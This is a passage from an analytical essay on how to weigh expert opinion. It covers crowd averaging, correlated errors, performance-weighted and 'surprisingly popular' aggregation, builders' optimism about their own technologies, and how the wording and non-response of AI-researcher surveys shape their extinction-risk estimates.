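The spread is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average. Suppose the true figure is 10% and four experts say 4%, 9%, 12% and 23%. Their average is 12%, so its squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 36, 1, 4 and 169, with a mean of 52.5. The squared distances from 12 are 64, 9, 0 and 121, so the spread is 48.5. The squared error of the average equals the mean individual squared error minus the spread, 52.5 − 48.5 = 4.

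Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Many people don't realize this. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 adults about a committee of five who forecast attendance at films and were typically wrong by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 said 30. That would be correct only if all five always erred on the same side, because the average does better whenever some guess too high and others too low.

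An individual can still be more accurate than the average, as the expert who said 9% was in the example above. A wide spread also doesn't guarantee an accurate average. If all four experts had answered 16 points higher, their spread would still be 48.5, but their average would be 28% and its squared error 324. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* gives a real example of such a shared bias. A crowd of about 5,000 guessed the height of the Eiffel Tower well, with an average of 344 metres against a true height of 324. But the same crowd's average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, and the answer is 134. Stafford suspects that people were counting the emperors they could remember.

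Correlated error is the part of their mistakes that experts share, and a short derivation gives its effect on the average. Let each of n judges make an error with mean zero and variance σ², and let the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is the sum of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ². To get the average we divide the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

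[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the number of judges, n, grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero but ρ stays the same. If ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average cannot fall below 0.3σ², which is what about 3.3 independent judges would achieve. The table gives the number of independent judges who would do as well as a correlated crowd.

| Judges asked | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
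| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2,800 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A survey of 2,800 researchers is therefore hardly more accurate than a survey of 100, though it measures researchers' opinions more precisely. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, expect different people's forecasts to usually be highly correlated. But Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, cite earlier research on technical panels that found large error correlations for very few experts. Measuring ρ requires many questions with known answers, so nobody can measure it for estimates of human extinction. Researchers who read the same papers and use the same systems probably make many of the same errors.

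### What an insider has to beat

Suppose researchers' estimates of a risk typically miss by 10 percentage points, so that σ² = 100. With ρ = 0.3, the average of a large survey has an expected squared error of about 30, or a typical miss of 5.5 points. An insider is a better guide than the survey only if her expected squared error is below 30, which requires her to be nearly twice as accurate as her typical colleague.

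The listener also has to identify the exceptional insider. If she typically misses by 3 points, her expected squared error is 9. A listener who tries to pick her out succeeds with probability q and otherwise picks an ordinary researcher, whose expected squared error is 100. Choosing one person beats the survey, whose expected squared error is 30, only if 9q + 100(1 − q) is less than 30, which requires q to be above 77%. Few outsiders could honestly claim to identify a field's best forecaster that reliably.

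A listener can also combine the insider's opinion with the survey average. Suppose an insider is no more accurate than anyone else, with an expected squared error of 100, but her errors are independent of her colleagues' because she has seen different evidence. The best combination gives her a weight of 30/(30 + 100), or 23%, and the survey average 77%. This lowers the expected squared error from 30, for the survey average alone, to 23. If her errors were as correlated with her colleagues' as theirs are with each other, she would be equivalent to a 2,801st respondent and her opinion would change almost nothing. An ordinary engineer with unusual evidence can therefore deserve far more weight than a famous scientist working from the same papers as the rest of the field. Having independent evidence is a stronger reason to listen to insiders than the claim that they are cleverer than the people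 who answer surveys.

### Whether followers add evidence

Goldman's rule that blind followers add no evidence covers the extreme case of correlated error. In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady agreed with Goldman that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denied that agreement must be independent to count as evidence. He also argued that Goldman's formal proof relies on an unjustified assumption.

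People who adopt a critic's claim without checking it can still add evidence if they are good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose a listener thinks a critic is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful critics are right 90% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. If the critic makes a yes-or-no claim that the listener had thought 50% likely, the listener should now think it 70% likely. Then a colleague who knows the critic's work, but nothing about the technology, adopts the claim. He follows careful critics 60% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, so his support raises the chance that the critic is careful from 50% to 75%, and the chance that the claim is true from 70% to 80%.

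Goldman could accept this example, because his rule covers only followers who would be equally likely to agree whether the claim was true or false. This colleague is more likely to agree with true claims, since careful people make more of them. How many real followers are like him remains in dispute. Coady drew on the economics of information cascades, in which people sensibly copy those who decided before them. Suppose each person has private evidence that supports the right answer two times in three. If the first two people choose the same answer, the third should join them even if her own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after her. One time in nine, the first two are both misled, and thousands of people may then copy their mistake. Economists have offered the routine removal of children's tonsils, common until the 1960s and often unnecessary, as an example of doctors copying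 one another like this.

How much weight an outsider should give the number of experts on each side depends on how many of them looked at the evidence before they knew what their colleagues thought.

### Mean, median and log-odds

"The average" of a survey can mean several things, and for small risks they can differ a lot. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%.

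The mean is the right choice for a listener who thinks one of the five researchers has the correct view but has no idea which. Each view then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall probability of catastrophe is 13.2%. Page's equation also applies to the mean, not the median. The median suits a listener who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks, or who suspects that some people answered carelessly. If the last researcher had answered 99% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 23% and the median would stay at 5%. But the median also discounts informed minorities. It would still be 5% if the two most worried researchers had found proof of the danger and both answered 99%.

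A third method converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages those, and converts the result back. On this scale the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, which seems right for small risks, where people disagree by factors and not by fixed amounts. But one researcher answered 0%, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so that answer alone would make the result 0% whatever the other four said. If that person meant one in a thousand, the result is 3.5%, and if they meant one in ten thousand, it is 2.2%, though the mean would be almost the same in both cases.

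Averaging log-odds is also different from taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that 1% and 99% have an arithmetic mean of 50% but a geometric mean of 9.95%. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the event won't happen is also 9.95%, but the two results should add up to 100%. Averaging the log-odds gives 50%.

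All these methods can understate what a group knows, because each gives a result between the lowest and highest answers. Suppose three engineers each start with a 10% prior, and each finds an independent sign of danger with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each arrives at 25%, so any average of their answers is also 25%. Someone with the same prior who heard all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds of 1:9 by 27 and arrive at 75%. If a survey collects only probabilities, its readers can't tell whether the engineers made three different discoveries or all read the same memo, in which case 25% would be correct.

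### Choosing better judges by their records

If experts differ in skill, averaging the answers of a few good ones may be more accurate than trusting one expert or averaging them all. Mannes and colleagues tested this on 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, which nearly 1,400 people had made in laboratory studies, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. They ranked the judges by past accuracy and averaged the answers of the top few. The average of the top three to six beat the top-ranked judge almost every time and did at least as well as the average of the whole panel. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), drew on 90 data sets and favoured groups of five. It reports that averaging often beats even the person whom a group perceives as its most knowledgeable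 member.

The top-ranked judge tends to do worse later because a top ranking is partly luck. In January 2006 the Wall Street Journal named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of its panel of roughly 50 economists over the previous six months. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Averaging a small group of judges reduces the risk of relying on someone who was lucky, and it loses little accuracy compared with averaging a large crowd. If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.3, five judges of ordinary skill are worth 2.3 independent ones, while thousands are worth only 3.3. Choosing five modestly better judges makes up the difference.

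Selecting experts by their track records requires questions with known answers. Without those answers, Mannes and colleagues note, people tend to mistake confidence or talkativeness for expertise. No one has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and a list of AI's most decorated scientists would rank them by research achievements rather than forecasting accuracy.

Budescu and Chen proposed a different way to find good judges, one that rewards useful dissent. They measured each person's contribution as the difference between the accuracy of the crowd's average with and without that person. Suppose an event happens after nine people gave it a 20% chance and a tenth gave it 80%. The tenth person gets credit for raising the average from 20% to 26%. Someone who says 90% when everyone else does gets no credit, however accurate the forecast, because the average would be the same without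 them.

Their first test used a website where 1,233 volunteers, most of them novices, forecast 104 events in politics, business and similar subjects. Of the 420 who had answered at least ten questions, 220 had made a positive contribution. Budescu and Chen weighted those 220 in proportion to their contributions and ignored the rest. To avoid overstating the method's accuracy, they calculated the weights for each event from the other events only. On a scale where 100 is perfect and an uninformative 50% forecast scores 75, the contribution-weighted average scored 88.3, the plain average of the 420 scored 83.7, and weighting people by their own past accuracy scored 77.4. On 90 later events, contribution weighting beat the plain average 71 times.

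The second test, which was less encouraging, used forecasts of European inflation and economic growth that professionals gave to the European Central Bank between 1999 and 2011. For inflation, an average of the six best contributors did better than the average of all the forecasters, but groups of fewer than three did worse. For growth, neither the plain average nor the weighted one beat a forecaster who spread the probability equally over the seven possible ranges. The professionals apparently knew very little about future growth, so no method could extract much from their forecasts. Skill didn't carry over well between the two subjects, as 41% of the forecasters helped the crowd on one and harmed it on the other.

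Contribution weighting needs a steady supply of questions whose answers become known, so nobody can apply it directly to an unprecedented risk. It could still identify researchers who had been right about AI when their colleagues were wrong. But skill at forecasting inflation carried over poorly to forecasting growth, so that record would be only modest evidence that their forecasts of catastrophe are accurate.

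### Testing experts on neighbouring questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safety and other engineering risks, developed a method for cases where nobody can check the answer that matters. Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The analyst already knows the true answers or will learn them later. In a study of food poisoning, one question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The experts answer each question with a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth.

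Cooke scores experts on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible it is that an expert's stated probabilities are right. If seven of ten true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the accuracy score will be very low, because an expert whose ranges really had a 90% chance of containing the answer would miss that many in only about one of 110,000 sets of ten questions. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well just by making them very wide. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight, and experts whose statistical accuracy is too low get no weight at all.

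Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with between 4 and 21 experts. They calculated weights from 80% of a study's calibration questions, used them to combine the experts' answers to the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible division. The weighted combination scored higher than an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. It scored higher because its ranges were narrower, although its statistical accuracy on new questions was slightly lower. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted combination scored higher in 42.

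Cooke co-wrote both tests of his own method, and other researchers have been less impressed. In an early check, Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time and predicted it from the rest. The weighted combination beat the equal-weight average in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out luck. Colson and Cooke reply that this check is unfair because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong. For example, if one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and the tosses come out even, the two deserve equal weight. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combination gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%.

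Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They randomly shuffled the answers in each panel among its members 1,000 times. If the experts were equally skilled, the real panel's average accuracy should have ranked in the top 5% of shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at judging how uncertain they should be, but most are poor at it. About three quarters of the 530 experts gave ranges that a standard statistical test would reject.

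Picking out the single best expert is still difficult. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. When the analysts recalculated each expert's weight using different sets of 13 of those questions, seven experts each received all the weight with some sets and none with others.

This method needs known answers only to related questions, so analysts have been able to use it for melting ice sheets and volcanic hazards. An analyst could ask AI researchers for ranges on next year's test results or accident counts, then weight their estimates of catastrophe by how well they did. This would improve on equal weighting if both kinds of estimate depend on the same skill, but no one can check whether they do. Cooke and colleagues prefer interviews with tested experts to mailing a questionnaire to a large number of experts, which is roughly how a field average is produced.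 Even equal weighting worked better when experts had given ranges. In the ground-beef example, the true answer was 200 and the average of 48 experts' single best guesses was 533, but combining their full ranges and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200.

### Letting an informed minority win

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, devised a method that requires no track record. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

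"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city, while a minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally sure. But the people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no know that they are in the minority. If 60% would say yes when Philadelphia is not the capital and 90% would when it is, people unsure which is true will predict something between 60% and 90%. The actual figure is 60%, so the correct answer, "no", is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people choose it than the group predicted.

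Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

The artworks are the closest parallel to a rare catastrophe. Art professionals know that most works sell cheaply, and each of them allows for this when pricing an unfamiliar piece. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. Technology experts likewise all know that most new technologies don't end in disaster, and a majority vote among them could hide signs that a particular technology is an exception.

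This method doesn't need known answers, so researchers could try it on an unprecedented risk. A survey would ask AI researchers whether present evidence puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and what share of their colleagues would say yes. If 40% said yes and the average prediction was 25%, the method would select the minority's answer, because yes was more common than respondents predicted. Prelec and colleagues warn that the method can find only the answer that best fits the evidence respondents have, which may be incomplete or misleading.

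The surprisingly popular method is also harder to use for AI because it assumes that people know roughly how the votes would divide if each answer were true. Art dealers have seen plenty of expensive paintings, but no AI researcher has seen how the field votes before a catastrophe, so researchers' predictions would depend largely on what they hear from colleagues and the press. If worried researchers keep quiet in public, as Coxon said senior staff do, others will underestimate their number and "yes" will be surprisingly popular even if the worry is unfounded. If reporters mostly interview frightened researchers, people will overestimate the worry and "no" will win, regardless of the actual risk.

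## Whether builders of a technology see less risk in it than other experts

Averaging a group's opinions can't remove an error that everyone in the group shares, and the people who build a technology may all underestimate its risks. Social scientists have looked for this error by asking different kinds of experts the same questions. They often call experts who develop a technology upstream scientists, and experts who study or regulate its effects downstream scientists. Upstream scientists usually see less risk, but it is harder to say why, or which group is right.

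One of the larger surveys, *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), covered 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, wanted stricter environmental management, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. The objection about consent is a moral view, so technical knowledge of reactors can't refute it.

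Scientists' ratings of nuclear risk also varied with their employers, independently of their fields. Those in universities and in state and local government tended to rate the risks higher than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or for private research laboratories. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the most radioactive waste, and a state might have to host it, so they had different interests in how the risks were judged. But neither discipline nor employer identifies builders very well, since most chemists and many federal scientists have never worked on a reactor.

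### Developers, safety scientists and regulators

Nanotechnology allows a more direct comparison. It involves making materials with features a few billionths of a metre across, a scale at which familiar substances can behave in new ways. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of 404 American and Canadian experts: 180 developers, 121 safety scientists such as toxicologists, and 103 scientists and officials in government bodies, here called regulators.

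| | Developers | Safety scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Benefits somewhat or greatly outweigh risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Response rate | 16% | 33% | 32% |
| Men | 89% | 60% | 65% |
| Background in physical sciences only | 85% | 14% | 6% |

Most people in every group thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, so they disagreed mainly about by how much. Regulators answered "don't know" more often, but the gap remains when those answers are excluded. Among those who gave an opinion, about 69% of developers, 52% of safety scientists and 36% of regulators said that the benefits were much greater. Only 16% of the developers replied, which Beaudrie and colleagues attribute to old addresses. If developers' likelihood of replying depended on how worried they were, the 61% figure for developers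 is off by an unknown amount.

Someone who expects serious harm can still think the benefits are much greater than the risks, so the survey also measured perceived risk alone, in 14 situations such as cosmetics, fuel additives and emissions from factories. Developers gave the lowest average risk rating in every situation and regulators the highest. The differences were small, and statistically significant in 9 of the 14. All three groups ranked the situations in roughly the same order, with computer chips as the safest. They differed most over exposure at work, the risk that developers themselves face.

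Beaudrie and colleagues then used regression to estimate how well each characteristic predicted people's ratings with the others held fixed. Group membership alone explained only 4% of the variation in how risky people thought nanotechnology was. The gap between developers and safety scientists was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for gender, education and year of degree. The same was true of the gap between developers and regulators once they also adjusted for discipline and employer. They conclude that the attitudes typical of each group explain the differences better than group membership does.

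This conclusion may understate the effect of people's jobs. About 97% of the regulators worked for government, compared with 8% of the developers, so adjusting for employer removes much of the difference between a regulator and a developer. Adjusting for attitudes can also hide a job's effect. If ten years of making nanotubes persuade a chemist that they pose no new risks, her job has lowered her estimate of the danger, but the regression shows this as an effect of her attitude.

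The best predictor of how much risk a person saw in nanotechnology was how much they saw in ten other technologies and products, including nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines. But the three groups gave those similar average ratings, so this explains why individuals disagreed but not why the groups did. Relative to the whole sample, developers rated nanotechnology as less risky than the other technologies, and regulators rated it as more risky. The developers' unusually low ratings were therefore specific to their own technology.

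### In the laboratory

*Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) describes the same divide between nanoscientists and toxicologists. Johansson spent a year in laboratories in Sweden and another in California, and interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists. Most of the nanoscientists gave little thought to the dangers of their materials, and some spoke of them with affection. One said the materials were "like babies" and needed educating. The toxicologists watched nanoparticles kill cells, and one of them saw tiny needles when looking through an electron microscope at a clay used in paint and toothpaste, and told Johansson that this was the reason for now wearing a mask.

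The two groups nevertheless followed the same safety rules, which regulators and laboratories had written for larger particles. Some toxicologists even used a trick they called "the Michael Jackson", wearing a glove on one hand to hold samples and typing with the bare one. This increased their exposure because they had to touch the samples with both hands when changing them. Johansson found no clear difference in how the groups managed risk at work, and noticed the divide only when he asked them to talk about risk.

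In 2007 Powell found a similar divide in interviews with 20 scientists. According to Johansson and Boholm, she explained it by the scientists' views of their roles. Upstream scientists see their role as bringing about progress, while downstream scientists see theirs as protecting health and the environment. Johansson and Boholm add that the two groups have separate laboratories, journals and conferences. Scientists in the same group therefore probably make correlated errors.

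Builders sometimes see more risk than the public does. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 363 heavily cited American nanoscientists and 1,015 members of the public identically worded questions. The scientists worried less about lost privacy, lost jobs, terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots, but more about pollution and new health problems. Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists and officials had been discussing the lack of safety research while the public heard little about it. A developer can worry more than the average citizen and less than a toxicologist, so this result is compatible with the gap between developers and regulators. The sample may also have included some toxicologists. In AI, by contrast, PsyPost's *experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*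 reports that specialists saw lower personal risks than the public across 71 scenarios.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) found that the people closest to a technology often have more doubts about it than those who rely on it, which seems to contradict the surveys. He had studied the guidance of American nuclear missiles. Nobody could test these by firing them at the Soviet Union, so engineers had to infer the missiles' wartime accuracy from flights over test ranges.

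His diagram plots uncertainty against distance from the people who produce the knowledge. The producers are moderately uncertain, presumably because they know which assumptions went into the figures. Uncertainty is lowest, forming the trough, among committed users, who rely on the figures but did not work them out themselves. It is highest among people who distrust the whole programme or favour a rival, such as Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers to missiles and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

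A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the trough's horizontal axis measures more than one thing. Goldwater's doubts about the missiles had more to do with his views on how to fight the Cold War than with his distance from the guidance laboratories. The objection is a good one, and it means an outsider can't use distance alone to work out how certain a person should be.

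The conflict with the nanotechnology survey is smaller than it seems, because experts who develop a material don't necessarily produce the knowledge about its safety. A chemist who grows nanotubes knows first-hand how to grow them, but she depends on toxicologists to find out what they do to lungs. On safety she is a committed user, and MacKenzie's diagram would put her in the trough. The rates of "don't know" answers fit this, since they were 11% for developers and 16% for safety scientists. The regulators' 23% fits less well, since they also rely on other people's toxicology. They may have been more doubtful because they had no commitment to the technology, or because fewer of them did research.

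The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the trough on the people who build computer models of the climate. *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) draws on her interviews and the time she spent among the modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. She disputed the assumption that producers are always the best judges of their own work, because the modellers were sometimes less able than users to spot a model's faults. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on the blog Climate Audit, quotes her account of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Meteorologists there who wanted to check the models against observations complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality" and kept out ideas from outside.

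Those meteorologists were not neutral, since they wanted more access to the models. Lahsen warned against using her study as a cheap shot at modellers. In a comment reproduced in Inkstain's *Trusting the Models* (2006), she says nobody has privileged access to reality, including scientists who work mainly with observations. She also agreed with a reader that modellers as a whole know the pitfalls well and partly correct one another. Her study is evidence that builders can miss faults that others see, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

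Lahsen also found producers and users hard to tell apart, because a climate model has many parts and several groups build it. A scientist who writes the code for clouds may know its weaknesses but trust another team's ocean code, and so be a skeptical producer of one part and a confident user of the rest. This also complicates the idea of an insider, since people who work on a large system usually have access to only a small piece of it.

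A builder may also have doubts and not express them. In *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of people who model infectious diseases, one modeller told an interviewer that it was "very dangerous" to begin by telling policymakers you don't believe the model. Another feared that officials would ignore good advice if it came with too many reservations. Builders like these might sound like committed users in public but privately be nearly as uncertain as MacKenzie expected.

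### Why builders might be calmer

Developers may see less risk because they know more about the products, such as whether a product seals its particles in or lets them escape. But toxicologists, who study harm directly, saw more risk than developers did. The 14 ratings also show little sign that developers had special knowledge. If developers knew that certain uses were safer than others believed, the gaps would probably be large for those uses and small elsewhere, but developers' ratings were lower by a fairly similar amount throughout. Safety scientists could also be mistaken, because people who spend their days looking for damage may come to think it is more common than it is.

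Career interest explains the results of the nuclear survey better than those of the nanotechnology survey. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that experts' views differed by employer in ways their discipline couldn't account for, and Johansson and Boholm cite a study by Murphy that found something similar among experts on smoking. But in the nanotechnology survey, 82% of developers and 89% of safety scientists were academics, so company salaries can't explain much of the gap between them. Research grants might explain more of it, because developers' funding depends on a technology's promise, while toxicologists' funding depends on its possible dangers.

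A chemist may also grow fond of a material after years of working with it, or she may have entered the field because she already admired it. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations. That would require surveying students before they specialize and again some years later. Beaudrie and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, the share of time people spent on nanotechnology had no significant effect on how much risk they saw in it, which is slight evidence against attachment through daily contact. Choice of field remains plausible, but people would have to be drawn to nanotechnology in particular, since developers rated other technologies much as regulators did.

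General social and political values also had no significant effect in the final regression, but views about regulation did. People who favoured precaution saw more risk, and developers favoured it least. But anyone who thinks a material is dangerous has a good reason to want precaution, so beliefs about risk may shape views about regulation rather than the reverse.

Developers' opinion deserves extra weight if they are less worried because they are better informed, but less weight if the reason is attachment to their work. Neither survey can show which explanation is right, because neither compared the experts' answers with the harm that later occurred. When two groups' estimates differ, at least one is wrong, but the actual risk could be higher than both estimates, lower than both or in between.

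### Warnings and surveys from optimistic builders

If builders do lean towards optimism, a warning from one of them should count for more than the same warning from a regulator. To see how much more, imagine that each expert's evidence adds up to a score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 if the technology is safe or 1 if it is dangerous. A regulator warns when her score is above 1, while an optimistic builder warns only when his is above 2.

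The regulator would warn about 16% of safe technologies and 50% of dangerous ones, so her warning has a likelihood ratio of 3.2. The builder would warn about 2.3% of safe technologies and 16% of dangerous ones, a ratio of 7. A listener who starts with a 10% probability that the technology is dangerous, and who chose the expert in advance, should move to 26% after the regulator's warning and to 44% after the builder's. If the expert says nothing, the listener should drop to 6.2% for the regulator but only to 8.7% for the builder, because an optimistic builder would probably stay silent even about a dangerous technology.

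If builders are calm because they have better evidence, their warnings again deserve extra weight, but so does their reassurance. A builder's warning is therefore strong evidence whichever explanation is right, but the weight their reassurance deserves depends on why they are calm.

All this assumes that the builder who warns was as optimistic as the others. Some people join a company because they already fear its technology and hope to make it safer, and a warning from one of them is more like the regulator's. It helps to know what the person thought when they took the job and which part of the system they worked on. Coxon's work on pretraining put him in a good position to judge how models acquire their abilities, but he may have relied on colleagues for much of what he knew about other matters, such as safeguards added later.

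A survey's overall result depends on how many builders are in the sample. Beaudrie and colleagues drew their developers from a pool of over 5,700 authors and their safety scientists from a list of over 1,600, and identified 400 regulators. If they had surveyed everyone in those pools and received the same pattern of answers, about 56% would have said that the benefits greatly outweigh the risks. Giving the three groups equal weight lowers the figure to 44%. The pool sizes also depend on the researchers' selection rules, since a developer needed at least five well-cited papers to qualify and a safety scientist did not.

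Nobody has measured how much of the gap is error, so a reader can't correct the combined figure by subtracting a standard amount for optimism. The simplest remedy is to publish each group's answers separately, because a reader who saw only the combined 56% would not learn that 28% of the regulators agreed.

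## What surveys of AI researchers measure and whom they miss

The mix of people in a sample and the wording of the questions can change a field's average opinion. Both affect the most often quoted figures about AI, which come from the surveys AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest of these surveys, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, says her team looked for everyone who had recently published at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal) and wrote to the roughly 20,000 people whose contact details it could find. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received $50. About 15% of the people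 contacted answered at least one question.

The survey had too many questions for one person to answer, so the team gave most of them to randomly chosen parts of the sample. For example, each respondent estimated dates for only four of 39 tasks. Random assignment also makes it possible to test the effect of wording. If two random groups see different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must have caused the difference.

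AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

### One risk in four wordings

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey gave two estimates of the risk of something like human extinction. They answered one of three short questions, chosen at random, and a longer question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

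| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

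Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people could also use AI to engineer a virus, for instance. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet the respondents asked about loss of control gave a higher median estimate. Chance could explain a gap of this size in a single survey, but the 2022 survey also had medians of 5% for any route and 10% for loss of control. Perhaps respondents gave higher estimates because a disaster is easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

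The two medians exaggerate the difference between the groups. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. In one group 47% did so, and in the other 51%. The same thing happened between surveys. The median for the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but with the three short questions combined, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%.

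In the longer question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That assumption should, if anything, raise the estimate, because such machines are the most likely way for AI to cause extinction. But the mean for the worst outcome was 9%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes a mean of 16.2% for the general short question. Respondents probably gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to four others.

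Wording had even larger effects on questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others were asked when it would reach certain probabilities, and they gave it a 50% chance within 17 years. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

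One experiment suggests that survey estimates of extinction risk could be far too high. Karger and colleagues (2023) gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. In her reply for AI Impacts, Grace points out that researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that someone who really means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave 10% or 50%. Grace addresses rounding well, but she is less convincing on the possibility that people had no settled estimate and made one up when asked. If they did, the format of the question could matter a great deal.

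A gap of five percentage points between an insider's estimate and the survey median is too small to interpret, because rewording the survey question can produce a gap just as large.

### Who answered and who didn't

Some researchers told Scientific American that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm, pointing first to its funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, two backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI one of its main concerns. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. The funding could still have influenced which subjects the team chose to ask about, but the questions are public, so readers can judge them.

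Dietterich, who declined to take part, also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. That is true of the longer question but not of the three short ones. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But the loss-of-control question names a general cause and produced the highest answers, so vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated answers to the other questions.

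Non-response is harder to dismiss, because about 85% of the people contacted gave no answers. In Grace's data, 95% of those who answered any question got to the end, so few of them left when they reached the questions about extinction. But people could look at the first three pages without answering, and about 15% of those who looked then left, while others never opened the survey.

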